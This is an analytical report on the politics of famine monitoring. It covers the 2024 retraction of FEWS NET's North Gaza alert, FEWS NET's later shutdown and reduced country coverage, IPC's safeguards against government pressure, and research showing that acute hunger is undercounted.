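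The next day the US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly called the alert's data "outdated and inaccurate" and its release "irresponsible". He said FEWS NET had based the alert on a population of 65,000 to 75,000, when only 7,000 to 15,000 civilians remained. He cited estimates of 5,000 to 9,000 from Israel's COGAT and 10,000 to 15,000 from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The low end of Lew's range, 7,000, is the midpoint of COGAT's, so it depends on an estimate from a party to the war.

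### What the population figure changes

At the famine threshold of 2 deaths a day per 10,000 people, an area with *N* people would have 2 × *N* / 10,000 deaths a day.

| People in the area | Source of the figure | Threshold, deaths a day | Threshold, deaths in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | November estimate in the alert, high end | 15 | 1,350 |
| 65,000 | November estimate in the alert, low end | 13 | 1,170 |
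| 15,000 | Lew and UNRWA, high end | 3 | 270 |
| 10,000 | UNRWA, low end | 2 | 180 |
| 7,000 | Lew, low end | 1.4 | 126 |
| 5,000 | COGAT, low end | 1 | 90 |

The alert's range of 2 to 15 deaths a day matches the threshold for 10,000 and 75,000 people, the lowest and highest population estimates. The range was probably calculated from the threshold, though it reads like a forecast of how many people would die.

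If so, FEWS NET had already allowed for most of Lew's objection. JTA reports that the alert cited both the November estimate and a more recent one of 10,000 to 15,000 people. *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, Associated Press, 2024) reports that FEWS NET also said in the alert that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 people remained.

With Lew's figure of 7,000 to 15,000 people, the crisis is smaller in scale. The population needs far less food, and the famine threshold falls to between 1.4 and 3 deaths a day. The test for famine stays the same, because 1.4 deaths a day among 7,000 people is the same rate as 15 among 75,000.

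A smaller population could still affect the rate indirectly, since each person would get more of whatever food arrived. Aid groups told the Associated Press that only about a dozen trucks of food and water had got in since roughly October. If each truck carried 20 tonnes of food, and the people there shared it evenly over the 79 days of siege up to 24 December, 75,000 people would have had about 40 grams each a day, 10,000 people about 300 grams, and 7,000 people about 430 grams. The monthly minimum that the Famine Review Committee later used for the whole Strip works out at nearly a kilogram per person a day. The calculation ignores stored food and everyone who ate some of the supplies before leaving. It suggests that FEWS NET needed to recheck how severe the shortage was, but not that the shortage would disappear. If the fittest fled and the old and sick stayed, the death rate among those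 remaining could have been higher.

The alert's judgment that two thresholds had already been passed was weaker than its population figures. FEWS NET had no staff in Gaza, and aid workers could barely enter the area it was judging. The United Nations' *Noon briefing of 24 December 2024* (2024) reported that Israel had rejected 48 of 52 UN requests to reach the besieged areas that December. The same restrictions made it hard to count the population or measure malnutrition.

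### USAID's account of the retraction

USAID, the US aid agency that funded FEWS NET, told Knickmeyer that it had reviewed the alert before publication, noted "discrepancies" in the population estimates and some other data, and asked FEWS NET to explain how these uncertainties affected its famine prediction. USAID said it had sent these comments before Lew spoke out, and that FEWS NET "did not resolve any of these concerns" and published anyway. USAID then asked for a retraction. FEWS NET officials did not answer Knickmeyer's questions, so this is only USAID's account.

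The agency's request for an explanation was ordinary scientific criticism. If its timeline is right, it had technical doubts before the ambassador intervened. A spokesperson also noted that the review committee had not examined the alert, according to Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism* (2024). That was a fair complaint, given how close the alert was to a famine classification.

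Other parts of the account are less consistent. The spokesperson told Jewish Insider that FEWS NET had released the alert without considering recent population estimates, although JTA found one in the alert. The spokesperson also said USAID had asked for the alert to "be made more accurate", but USAID told the Associated Press in a statement that it had asked for a retraction.

FEWS NET could have answered the objection about population with a correction that showed the threshold for each estimate, and USAID could have published its comments alongside the correction. Retracting the alert removed the warning about blocked food as well as the disputed number. FEWS NET was in a poor position to refuse because its only funder had asked for the retraction.

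The US government also had an interest in whether FEWS NET found famine. In October it had given Israel 30 days to let in more aid or risk losing some military support. In November it decided that Israel had made enough progress. A famine finding in December would have cast doubt on that decision. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, told Knickmeyer that worry about funding "Israel's starvation strategy" appeared to have influenced USAID. Scott Paul of Oxfam America accused Lew of using his political power to undermine an expert agency, but stressed that he wasn't judging the alert's data or methods. No public evidence shows what motivated the officials.

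FEWS NET promised to re-release the alert in January with updated data, but it seems never to have done so. Its Gaza page lists no reports between the November 2024 alert and one from August 2025. The projection didn't get a fair test either, because a ceasefire in January brought in food and changed the policy the projection depended on.

### The shutdown and return of FEWS NET

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline. Its analysts had combined NASA images and US climate data with food prices and farm data, according to NPR (2025). Alex de Waal of the World Peace Foundation compared the loss to a hospital's X-ray machines suddenly shutting down.

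Official permission was not enough to restart the work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeatedly said that he had exempted lifesaving programmes from the freeze, and a source told CNN that USAID had indicated the exemption would cover FEWS NET. But aid workers didn't know what they could restart or when. USAID staff and contractors said most humanitarian programmes were still stopped because nobody in Washington was processing payments or managing contracts.

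FEWS NET published one report in May, compared with the dozens it normally publishes in a year, according to Mersie (2025) in *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. Its website returned in late June, as the State Department prepared to take over its management from USAID. In a statement on the relaunch, FEWS NET (2025) described the shutdown as a "brief pause" during a review of foreign aid. It promised to restore full coverage in the coming months and said its teams would work to fill the gaps in data collection. The teams could ask traders to recall spring food prices, but could no longer measure what children had weighed in April.

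The shutdown shows that a funder can stop a monitor from reporting without disputing any of its ratings. It is poor evidence of an attempt to suppress famine findings, because the freeze stopped many other programmes too.

FEWS NET's published findings on Gaza didn't become milder after it moved to the State Department. Its first update after the relaunch described "mass starvation and hunger-related deaths" there. In an August 2025 alert, FEWS NET (2025) joined in the IPC's famine findings for Gaza and added that famine was possibly under way in North Gaza too. These findings were at least as awkward for Israel and its main ally as the retracted alert. The August alert was still listed on FEWS NET's website in July 2026.

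### The countries that FEWS NET stopped covering

FEWS NET published its last known analysis of Gaza in November 2025. In July 2026 it was still asking readers of its Gaza page to check back while it restored coverage after a "brief pause in operations". The gap may have an ordinary explanation, since FEWS NET had set up the series as special reporting on the Israel–Hamas war and the fighting had since eased. But IPC still expected hunger in Gaza to worsen by December 2026.

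Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen were next. Jeremy Konyndyk, the former US disaster relief chief, now heads the advocacy group Refugees International. On a flight to Somalia in early August 2026, he found a grey outline on FEWS NET's map where the country's ratings should have been, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). FEWS NET's regular brief on peak food aid needs, published on 14 August, omitted all three countries.

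The State Department told NPR that FEWS NET's coverage had historically varied with "shifts in need, policy priorities, access, cost-efficiency, and other factors". It didn't say which of these applied to each country.

Lower need can't explain the gap in Somalia. In May, FEWS NET spokesperson Hannah Button warned that famine "could rapidly emerge" in parts of the south if the harvest failed, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). In June, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) identified extreme flooding as a further danger. Lower need explains the gap in Afghanistan a little better, because FEWS NET expected fewer people there to need food aid than a year earlier. Access is difficult in all three countries, but FEWS NET still published on Somalia and Yemen in June. Outsiders can't check the cost argument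 without seeing what each country's reporting costs. The most revealing item on the department's list is "policy priorities", because it means that a country's coverage can depend on US foreign policy.

Konyndyk thought the administration was avoiding evidence of what its aid cuts had done. If FEWS NET kept reporting, he told NPR, "they're basically documenting the damage of their own decisions". The United States had frozen nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia in January, after accusing officials there of seizing food aid. According to Devex, it had also barred aid money for Afghanistan and Yemen, where it said money could go to terrorist groups. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid at the University of Massachusetts Boston, disputed this, writing that US food had not been reaching Houthi-held areas of Yemen and that evidence of widespread diversion by the Taliban was lacking.

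The pattern fits Konyndyk's explanation but doesn't prove it. In February the administration was also reported to be ending humanitarian funding for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Malawi, Mali, Niger and Zimbabwe, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Ends Lifesaving Aid to Seven African Nations* (2026). NPR lists none of these among the countries FEWS NET dropped. If officials wanted to hide the effects of every aid cut, they fell far short. They may have cared most about the three countries where a famine would attract the most attention, or they may have given low priority to countries where they no longer planned to spend money.

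The Rockefeller Foundation and former USAID staff objected to the gap in reporting on the three countries. On 31 August the State Department told NPR that reporting would resume in September. It is unclear whether it did, and the latest known FEWS NET outlooks for Somalia and Yemen are from June.

By November, all of FEWS NET's reporting was in doubt. It was still publishing on Ethiopia that month, but six people told Reuters that more than half of its field workers were due to lose their jobs by the end of the year for lack of funding (*US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff*, 2026). The sources said it would halt reporting, although State Department officials said they did not intend to close the service. Reuters called the December report critical for countries including Yemen and Somalia, which suggests that users still expected coverage of both. FAO and WFP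 also counted both countries among the hunger hotspots of highest concern (FAO, *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, 2026).

Congress may have been willing to pay for this kind of work despite the shortfall. The 2026 budget law provided considerable humanitarian funding and required an assessment of global food insecurity, according to the Center for Global Development's *Congress* (2026). The available reporting doesn't show whether lawmakers gave FEWS NET too little or the department chose to spend the money elsewhere.

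### Changing a finding and choosing not to look

When officials press a monitor to change or retract a finding, they usually leave evidence. The December 2024 alert contained numbers that reporters could check, and its removal drew more attention to them. Ending coverage of a country leaves less evidence, because there is no number to check and every rating the monitor still publishes can be accurate.

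Motive is also harder to prove, because no monitor has the money to cover every country and a funder has to set priorities. A decision to stop coverage looks more suspicious when hunger is getting worse, the funder gives no specific reason, and the funder's own conduct in the dropped countries is open to criticism. All three were true of Somalia in August 2026. The decision would look less suspicious if the funder had published its criteria in advance and applied them to friendly and unfriendly governments alike.

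Missing countries can also make global hunger appear to fall, as they did in the Global Report on Food Crises 2026. FEWS NET projected that 115 to 125 million people across the countries it covered would need food aid in December 2026. Yemen accounted for more than 10 percent of them and Afghanistan for 5 to 10 percent. Leaving out these two countries would cut the total by at least 17 million without any reduction in hunger. WFP's own global count fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, mainly because countries were missing from the data, according to the Center for Global Development.

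Without FEWS NET's data, relief planners can still know that a country is hungry, but they may not know where in the country to send food. Colin Thomas-Jensen, who advised USAID in 2024, told NPR that the data had helped the agency choose which towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive airdropped food.

The missing ratings are a particular problem for AI developers because those ratings would have shown what happened after aid stopped. A model trained on the remaining countries would learn mostly from places where aid continued and could underestimate hunger where a donor has withdrawn. Testing might not reveal the error, because the test cases would leave out the same countries.

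## The rules IPC and FEWS NET use to resist pressure

Most of IPC's protective rules limit what a host government can do to a famine finding. FEWS NET excludes host governments by doing its own analysis, but it is much less protected from the government that funds it.

### Four ways to start a famine review

None of the four ways to start a famine review formally requires a government's consent, although the first depends on a working group that a government official usually heads. The four ways, listed below, come from the terms of reference in the IPC Famine Review Committee's August 2025 report on Gaza.

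| What starts the review | Who could prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The working group concludes that an area is in Famine | Any member who can block agreement, including a government chair | Gaza 2025, where analysts projected famine in three governorates |
| The group cannot agree about a possible famine | A chair who postpones the analysis | Pibor, South Sudan, 2020 |
| IPC's central staff see evidence above the Phase 5 thresholds | The staff themselves, or anyone who keeps the evidence from them | Pibor, after a quality check found such evidence |
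| A partner organisation formally requests a review | The partners, if they fear reprisals | Sudan 2024, at FEWS NET's request |

Under the second route, a government that blocks agreement gives IPC a reason to call in outside experts, as South Sudan's government did in 2020. Sudan's officials obstructed the analysis itself in 2024, which left only the last two routes. FEWS NET's request worked. FEWS NET delivers no aid, so it has less to lose than most other partners, whose aid programmes need the host government's permission. If FEWS NET stops reporting at the end of 2026, IPC will lose the partner that used this route in Sudan.

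Every request also passes through IPC's central staff, who work from FAO's headquarters in Rome. They convene the committee, lead the team that prepares its evidence and supply its chair. In August 2025 Jose Lopez, the head of IPC, co-chaired the committee with one of his senior advisers. Masri and colleagues put the whole organisation at 60 paid staff and a budget of $8.5 million a year. No case shows a government stopping a review by lobbying this office, but the office would be an obvious target for a government that wanted to.

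The committee asks for raw survey data and keeps informants' evidence confidential. Confidentiality protects people who could lose their jobs or worse for speaking, but it also prevents outsiders from checking part of the evidence.

### Finding famine when one measurement is missing

A party could once prevent a famine finding just by preventing a survey of deaths. *Analysing Famine*, Maxwell and Hailey's shorter account of their six country studies, describes two ways of doing this. Data collection was blocked in South Sudan, while in Nigeria the insistence on collecting data quickly meant that nobody could rely on the result.

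IPC responded by adding the "Famine Likely" category in version 3.0 of its manual. Lopez said in WFP's *New guidelines enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* that the new manual would help analysts reach conclusions in conflicts with little or no access. If they had clear evidence of two famine conditions, they could now infer the third. "Famine Likely" was easy to mistake for a forecast. The later name, Famine "with reasonable evidence", makes it clearer that the doubt is about the evidence.

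This rule has probably done more than any other to make findings possible. The committee used the category for Pibor, Zamzam, Gaza governorate, al-Fashir and Kadugli. But an armed force that keeps out every survey team can still prevent a finding. In North Gaza in 2025, analysts put 40 percent of households in Phase 5, twice the famine threshold, but the committee declined to classify the area. Later that year, IPC judged that conditions in Dilling, a besieged Sudanese town, were similar to those in Kadugli, but left it unclassified for lack of data.

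The rule also makes findings easier to attack. When nobody has measured deaths, a critic can fairly ask, as Israel did in 2025, how the committee knows that enough people have died.

### Publishing without the government's endorsement

IPC can publish an analysis even if the government refuses to endorse it, adding a note about the refusal, as it did for Ethiopia in 2021.

The wording of these notes varies. The report on Ethiopia named the government that had withheld its endorsement. IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2025) has only a general disclaimer that the analysis does "not necessarily reflect the views of stakeholders in Palestine", so readers can't tell whether anyone objected. A note that names the government is more useful, and others can keep it when they reuse the figures. The *GRFC 2025 September Update*, for example, has a footnote stating that Sudan's government did not endorse the December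 2024 analysis. But a developer who copied only the numbers into a training set would lose that information.

IPC can also issue an alert without waiting for a working group. IPC (2026) explains in its February alert on Sudan that an alert cannot classify an area or estimate how many people are in each phase. IPC had projected that famine in al-Fashir and Kadugli would last through January. In the alert, it warned that conditions were getting worse and called for a new analysis "without delay", but it could not renew the famine classification. IPC's May analysis came about three months later. An alert therefore lets IPC issue a warning while a government is stalling, but without the phase ratings and population figures that donors use to divide money.

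### The two-week takeover rule

On 22 November 2024 IPC announced that its own experts would have to take over some government-led analyses. According to Masri and colleagues, the rule applies if the data suggest a famine and there are exceptional circumstances, such as the government stalling or interfering with the work. The experts then have two weeks to take over.

The rule might have helped in Zamzam. MSF published its survey in February 2024, so a takeover by mid-March and a review of two to three weeks could have produced a result in April. The committee's actual finding came on 1 August. An April review might not have found famine, since FEWS NET dates the famine to June, but even a statement that the camp was at risk of famine would have come two months before IPC's first such statement.

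Much depends on who decides when the time limit starts, which Reuters doesn't report. MSF's survey had no data on food and a borderline result on deaths, so a cautious official could have argued that it did not yet point to famine. Reuters also doesn't say whether the rule covers an armed group such as the Houthis, who led an analysis without being the recognised government.

The most likely use of the rule was in the Sudan analysis of December 2024. The government had interrupted the work in October, and IPC published a month after announcing the rule, despite the government's withdrawal. But it is unclear whether IPC formally invoked the rule, then or since. IPC's summary of its November 2025 analysis of Sudan doesn't mention a takeover, and by then there was no government-led analysis to take over. There was none in Gaza either, where IPC's own staff had headed the group from the start.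 IPC should announce each use of the rule and the date the two weeks began, so that outsiders can tell whether the rule deters governments or is going unused.

IPC doesn't control the surveys even when it takes over an analysis. A government that expects to lose control of the analysis can instead refuse travel permits to survey teams.

### Hiding analysts' names and counting the war

Analysts can also face pressure personally. When IPC began to assess Gaza in late 2023, it feared that Israel might target analysts who worked for aid groups there. Six participants told Masri and colleagues that a facilitator hid each person's identity before admitting them to the daily video call. Participants kept their cameras off and appeared under names such as "Analyst 1" and "Analyst 2". The Israeli military did not answer Reuters' questions about these precautions. COGAT said a new Israeli board was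 working on the safety of aid workers.

The calls let the work go ahead, and no report suggests that anyone's identity leaked. But analysts could not tell whether a confident colleague was a nutrition specialist or worked for an agency with a stake in the answer. Anonymity may also have made it easier to contradict a large agency. It would have helped the working group in Yemen less, because the officials making the threats were involved in the analysis.

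In its October 2024 guidance on conflict, IPC addresses a subtler pressure by telling analysts to consider how fighting cuts people off from food, raises prices and disrupts farming. Maxwell and Hailey count limits on conflict analysis as a form of political influence. A government at war would rather blame hunger on drought, and some of South Sudan's analysts had argued that conflict in Pibor was not a significant factor. Analysts who raise the subject can now cite the written guidance.

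It's hard to say how well the guidance has worked. allAfrica (2026) reports that IPC's October 2026 alert on Sudan lists conflict first among the causes of hunger. But IPC issued that alert itself, and a workshop chaired by a government at war would be a harder test of the guidance.

### FEWS NET's protections

FEWS NET can publish without the agreement of a host government or a working group, even when the official process has found nothing. In 2016 the official analysis of northeastern Nigeria did not suggest a famine. FEWS NET looked at rapid assessments from towns the army had just retaken from the armed group Boko Haram, and concluded that famine had probably been occurring there and was probably continuing in territory Boko Haram still held. Maxwell and Hailey say this kind of dissent is important, even though it annoys some other participants.

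FEWS NET is less protected from pressure by the US government. Its founders at USAID contracted the work to outside experts to get "independent, timely and evidence-based analysis", as Tim Hoffine told NPR. Contractors are outside an embassy's chain of command, so a diplomat can't order them to change a rating, but they depend on a client who can end the contract.

FEWS NET's reports also carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the US government's view. The disclaimer helps US officials as much as analysts, since an ambassador can tell an angry host government that the rating isn't American policy. But it doesn't stop those officials from asking FEWS NET to change a rating. FEWS NET's *Global Food Security Update* (2025) has the disclaimer on the same page as the news that FEWS NET was resuming work after being suspended by a US aid review.

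Neither protection prevented the retraction of the North Gaza alert in December 2024. A contract could offer more protection by giving FEWS NET the final decision on publication and requiring the funder to publish its technical objections, although the funder could still decline to renew the contract.

### When the committee holds back a warning

The Famine Review Committee also checks the claims of those who warn of famine. In a review published in June 2024, it did not find FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza plausible, according to the World Peace Foundation. The foundation's table of the committee's decisions shows that the committee projected famine for the north in March 2024, then in June gave the whole Strip the lesser designation "Risk of Famine".

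Rejecting an analysis means that the evidence has not persuaded the reviewers, not that they have found there is no famine. The decision still shows that the committee will disagree with a respected monitor when the monitor's conclusion is the more alarming one, which is some evidence against the charge that the committee always looks for famine.

FEWS NET lost two disputes over northern Gaza in 2024. In June, named specialists published a review criticizing its analysis. In December, the decisive objection came from its funder, and FEWS NET's alert was removed from its website. The June procedure is much better because other experts can check the reviewers' reasoning and point out errors.

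Strict review can also miss famines. Maxwell and Hailey argue that the system guards mainly against declaring a famine that isn't there, although more people die when it misses a real one. The rules they describe also require an area to have at least 10,000 people. The lowest US estimate for North Gaza in December 2024 was 7,000 civilians, which would have made the area too small to classify regardless of how severe the hunger was.

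Strict standards are also useful because governments could more easily dismiss real famines if IPC found famines on weak evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the standard for Famine high and set a lower one for alerts, provided that donors act on the alerts, which they often don't. IPC warned repeatedly before Somalia's 2011 famine, but large amounts of money arrived only after the famine finding in July. By then, almost half of the estimated 258,000 deaths had happened, according to a study that Masri and colleagues cite.

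### Should governments stay in the process?

Nicholas Haan, who came up with the idea for the IPC, argues that involving governments can be its greatest strength. When he was working on relief in Somalia in 2004, food was short and agencies had no consistent way to decide who needed it most. A man angry about his clan's share fired at aid workers. Haan wanted international experts and Somali leaders to judge the evidence together. He told Masri and colleagues that local people helped gather the evidence and were then more willing to accept hard decisions about where aid should go. He also thinks taking part helps countries solve their own problems.

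Haan also says clearly that the system's weakness is its assumption that governments will co-operate. Jeremy Konyndyk makes the same point more harshly, charging that the system gives belligerents a veto. Their views are closer than they sound, because Haan's example is about sharing out scarce aid, while Konyndyk is talking about governments that do not want a famine declared at all.

The cases support Konyndyk where the government is fighting a war. Ethiopian officials took part in the Tigray analysis and Sudanese officials led the one in Sudan, but both governments rejected the findings. However, Maxwell and Hailey judged that government-led systems in Kenya and Ethiopia worked more independently than South Sudan's, although election years caused trouble. They submitted that paper before the Tigray war. A government that has been a decent host for years can become a bad one within months,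 so the rules for removing it as chair have to exist beforehand.

Having someone other than the government chair the IPC can also cause problems, as it did in Somalia. The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit, the FAO unit that devised the scale, ran the IPC there from the beginning. After five donors to the IPC in Somalia raised concerns, the British government paid for a review. For *Independent Review of the IPC in Somalia*, Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Moallin (2023) interviewed more than 90 people from over 35 organisations and ministries. They found that the unit both chaired and facilitated the workshops, against IPC guidance, and relied on its own data. There was no proper working group. Several participants privately questioned some of the results but felt unable to change them.

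The unit still produced regular analyses in a very difficult country, and the reviewers accepted that its results might be technically sound, though they did not recheck the data. They complained that one organisation controlled a process that many were supposed to own. IPC's central staff and the Famine Review Committee had no authority over the unit and could only try to persuade it. Its reports were also hard to follow. During the drought of 2022, agency staff had to "translate" the results for their own managers, who came away with different views of how bad the situation was.

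Buchanan-Smith and colleagues proposed a working group and a steering committee, each with one national and one international co-chair. Above them, two to four respected senior people would step in when someone threatened the analysis. An international agency would host the secretariat at first and later hand it to the government. The co-chairs are a sensible check on each other. The handover is riskier, because Somalia's government, which is at war with al Shabaab, would then run the office that organises the analysis and publishes the results.

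On this evidence, governments should take part without controlling the result. Their staff can supply data, question other people's data and have their objections published. A government that is fighting in the area under analysis should not chair the group or decide when the report comes out. It may still retaliate by closing the country to surveys, as Ethiopia did, and no IPC rule can prevent that.

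### What Maxwell and Hailey recommend

Maxwell and Hailey interviewed 339 people for their six studies and concluded that nobody can remove politics from famine analysis, so the aim should be to manage it. They found interference most blatant where data and technical skills were weakest. Better training and better surveys therefore protect a finding as well as improving it. They also recommend that:

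- donors set a date for sharing the data before they pay for a survey;
- smaller and local organisations take a fuller part, to offset what they call the "loudest voice in the room";
- working groups have a formal way to dissent, because consensus need not mean unanimity;
- senior UN and agency officials handle political disputes, so that technical staff don't have to.

They also want better use of qualitative evidence. In one workshop, analysts rejected detailed field notes from an area where a random survey was impossible, but accepted a story about a colleague who had driven through it the month before and seen no crisis.

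Both men sit on the Famine Review Committee, as does Haan, so they are not neutral about its value. Their account is still persuasive because much of it concerns failures the committee never sees. In several countries, analysts and donors admitted to keeping two sets of figures, one for public use and one they believed. An AI model trained on the published set would learn from numbers that the people supplying them did not trust.

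Maxwell and Hailey doubt that automation will solve the problem, though some observers hope that an analysis involving fewer people would be less political. They argue that the new methods need at least as much data as the old ones and can bring biases of their own. They call for more research on machine learning, with care that it doesn't "simply replace one kind of influence with another".

Maxwell and Hailey describe how a working group under pressure can put many people in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5 without breaking nearly any of IPC's rules. In a hypothetical district, Phases 1 to 4 might hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of people, leaving none in Phase 5. This distribution is very unlikely unless food aid is reaching exactly the worst-off households, which Maxwell and Hailey say was not happening in South Sudan. They found several dozen cases there over several years. In Yemen in 2018,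 nearly half the districts that analysts examined for famine risk had the same pattern.

A compromise on Phase 4 suits everyone in the group, because Phase 4 is severe enough to keep funding coming but avoids the word "famine". If everyone accepts it, the group reports neither a famine nor a disagreement about one. Only IPC's central staff or a partner organisation can then start a review, and they would first have to notice a problem.

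## A test for hidden bias in ordinary hunger counts

Disputes over famine produce letters and rival reports. But if a working group records 18 percent of a district in Phase 3 or worse when the surveys point to 23, the district stays in Phase 2 and people outside the group are unlikely to hear about it. A single rating can't reveal such an undercount, but a pattern might appear across thousands of ratings. In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Nature Food, 2025), Lentz, Michelson and colleagues examined nearly 10,000 IPC area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and concluded that IPC misses about one acutely hungry person in five.

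### The suspicion of inflated counts

The researchers interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well, including its staff, members of the Famine Review Committee, working group analysts and donors. Interviewees commonly complained that working groups regularly and substantially exaggerated the number of people in crisis. One donor pointed out that members had an incentive to exaggerate because a higher number attracts money to the country. A former working group member thought people generally agreed on the phases but that the process "probably" overestimated the population. Interviewees also worried that groups favoured certain districts as political patronage, or to benefit the aid organisations working there. Nobody complained that the IPC was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

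Lentz and colleagues quote a 2016 article on humanitarian finance by Kristalina Georgieva and Sultan Nazrin Shah, who found "deep suspicion among donors" that agencies inflated figures to make up for funding gaps. The suspicion was sometimes justified, as in Houthi-held Yemen. But interviewees also called the IPC process a "black box", and people who can't see how a group reached its figure have little to judge the figure by except the group's incentives.

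### Looking for bunching at 20 percent

Economists devised the bunching method to study thresholds such as the income at which a higher tax rate begins. If far more people report earning just under the threshold than just over it, some of them have probably adjusted their earnings or their tax returns. Economists can infer this without knowing anyone's true income, assuming only that the number of people at each income would change smoothly if there were no threshold.

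In the IPC's case, the threshold is the 20 percent line for a Crisis rating. There is no natural reason for hunger in thousands of districts to pile up just below that line. Lentz and colleagues tested for a pile-up in three steps:

1. They sorted 9,394 area assessments into bins five percentage points apart, according to the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, and counted the areas in each bin.
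2. They fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) to the counts. To reduce the influence of the suspect bins on the curve, they left out the 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent bins one at a time and averaged the results.
3. They compared the real count in each bin, *n*, with the curve's prediction, *m*, and expressed the difference as (*n* − *m*) / *m*.

The 15 percent bin held 46 percent more areas than the curve predicted, so about a third of its areas were surplus. The 20 percent bin held only 3 percent fewer than predicted, which could be chance, but the 25 percent bin held 15 percent fewer and the 30 percent bin held 19 percent fewer. Together, the areas missing from these three bins roughly equal the surplus in the 15 percent bin.

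The 20 percent bin is almost full, which is odd because it should have the largest gap if groups were only moving borderline areas from 20 percent down to 15. Groups may also have moved areas from 25 percent down to 20, which would refill the bin. Or some groups may have raised areas to 20 percent to attract aid while others lowered theirs. The test measures only net movement, so overcounting in one country can hide cautious undercounting in another.

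Rounding could also produce much of the surplus. Most groups round to the nearest 5 percent, so they should record a district at 18 percent as 20. But a group that took the 20 percent threshold literally might write 15, because 18 is below it. The 15 percent bin would then cover everything from 12.5 up to 20 percent, 1.5 times the normal width, and would hold about 50 percent too many areas, close to the observed 46 percent. However, this habit would also leave the 20 percent bin about half empty, unless the groups rounded 23 and 24 down as well. Lentz and colleagues also looked at the smaller set of figures that groups had not rounded and found clusters at 17 to 19 percent, which rounding can't explain.

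The surplus persisted when the researchers tried curves of other shapes, and the largest concentration of areas was just below the threshold in every year except 2017, when the sample was smallest. However, the 10 percent bin was also short of areas. Some of the surplus at 15 percent may therefore have come from groups that could have written 10 percent and didn't care which of the two Phase 2 numbers they used. Allowing for this reduces the estimated undercount slightly.

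Bunching accounts for only a small part of the hunger that Lentz and colleagues think IPC misses. They estimate that it removed 16.3 million people from the counts, about 6 percent of the people in Phase 3 or worse in areas where the recorded share was between 15 and 30 percent. The test can't detect when a group records 15 percent of an area's people as in crisis and the true share is 40 percent. It would also miss a government that subtracted three percentage points from every district's figure, because the whole curve would shift and stay smooth.

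### Comparing the ratings with the surveys

To look beyond the threshold, Lentz and colleagues compared ratings with the survey results available to the groups for 1,849 assessments in 15 countries from 2020 to 2022. Surveys usually include several food security indicators, and the IPC manual has cut-offs for converting each one into a share of people in Phase 3 or worse. The researchers averaged those shares with equal weight and compared the average with the group's figure.

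An invented district of 200,000 people shows how this works.

| Indicator | What it measures | Share in Phase 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | How good and varied the diet is | 38% |
| Livelihood coping strategies | Selling assets or taking other drastic steps to get by | 29% |
| Reduced coping strategies index | Skipping meals and similar economies | 15% |
| Household hunger scale | Going without food altogether | 10% |
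| Average | | 23% |

The average implies 46,000 people in Phase 3 or worse and a rating of Crisis. The working group records 18 percent, or 36,000 people, which gives a rating of Stressed. By this measure, the group missed 10,000 of the 46,000, or about one in five.

The disagreement between the indicators is realistic. In Afghanistan in March 2021, the food consumption score put 77 percent of people in Phase 3 or worse, while the reduced coping strategies index put 15 percent there.

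Across the 1,849 assessments, the working groups counted 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the averages implied 293.1 million. The difference is 66.2 million, or 22.6 percent of the higher figure. The published paper puts it at about one in five, and an earlier version, *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, put it at one in four.

Lentz and colleagues also tried counting people by whichever indicator showed the worst hunger in each area, on the principle that anyone hungry by any measure has a right to food. In the invented district, that would be the 38 percent figure. This method gave a total of 488.2 million people, more than double the groups' count. They treat this as an upper limit, because an indicator that doesn't suit local conditions can greatly exaggerate hunger.

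UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* says that 66.2 million people in urgent need could go uncounted, but it doesn't make clear that this figure can include the same person more than once. The totals add up successive rounds, so someone in Afghanistan can appear four times, which makes the ratio more useful than the total.

The ratio also depends heavily on one country. The paper's supplement lists the population and average indicator results for each round. Multiplying each round's gap by its population gives a total of about 68 million, close to the published figure. About 43 million of that comes from three rounds in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Without Congo, the groups would have missed about one person in seven.

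The table compares six of the rounds, using simple averages across the areas in each.

| Round | Average of the indicators | Working group's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Congo, September 2021 | 43% | 26% |
| Ethiopia, May 2021 | 70% | 60% |
| Afghanistan, March 2021 | 42% | 34% |
| South Sudan, October 2022 | 61% | 53% |
| Sudan, May 2022 | 23% | 23% |
| Yemen, October 2020 | 41% | 50% |

The Ethiopian round matches the Tigray analysis in date and size. The government rejected that analysis, even though the analysts had recorded about ten points less hunger than their indicators suggested. Yemen is the main exception to the undercounting, and the authorities there wanted high figures. Political pressure could explain the exception, but so could the fact that the Yemeni analysts were updating old surveys after cuts in food aid.

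### Caution, expertise or pressure

The comparison depends on the average being closer to the truth than the group's judgement. IPC trains its analysts not to simply average indicators, because some suit a place better than others. In the invented district, analysts might know that people normally eat the same few foods, which makes the food consumption score look worse than it should. If they set that score aside, the other three indicators average exactly 18 percent. The group could also publish the same figure after allowing for a food delivery due next week, choosing the lower end of an uncertain range, or giving in to a chair who didn't want the district classified as in Crisis.

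Lentz and colleagues tested some of these explanations. Dropping any one indicator did not remove the overall gap, so no single misleading measure explains it. Expected food aid had at most a weak effect in Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check. But groups undercounted more when the indicators disagreed more. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the groups seem to fear being accused of exaggerating, so "when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, donors' belief that the counts are inflated has helped lower them.

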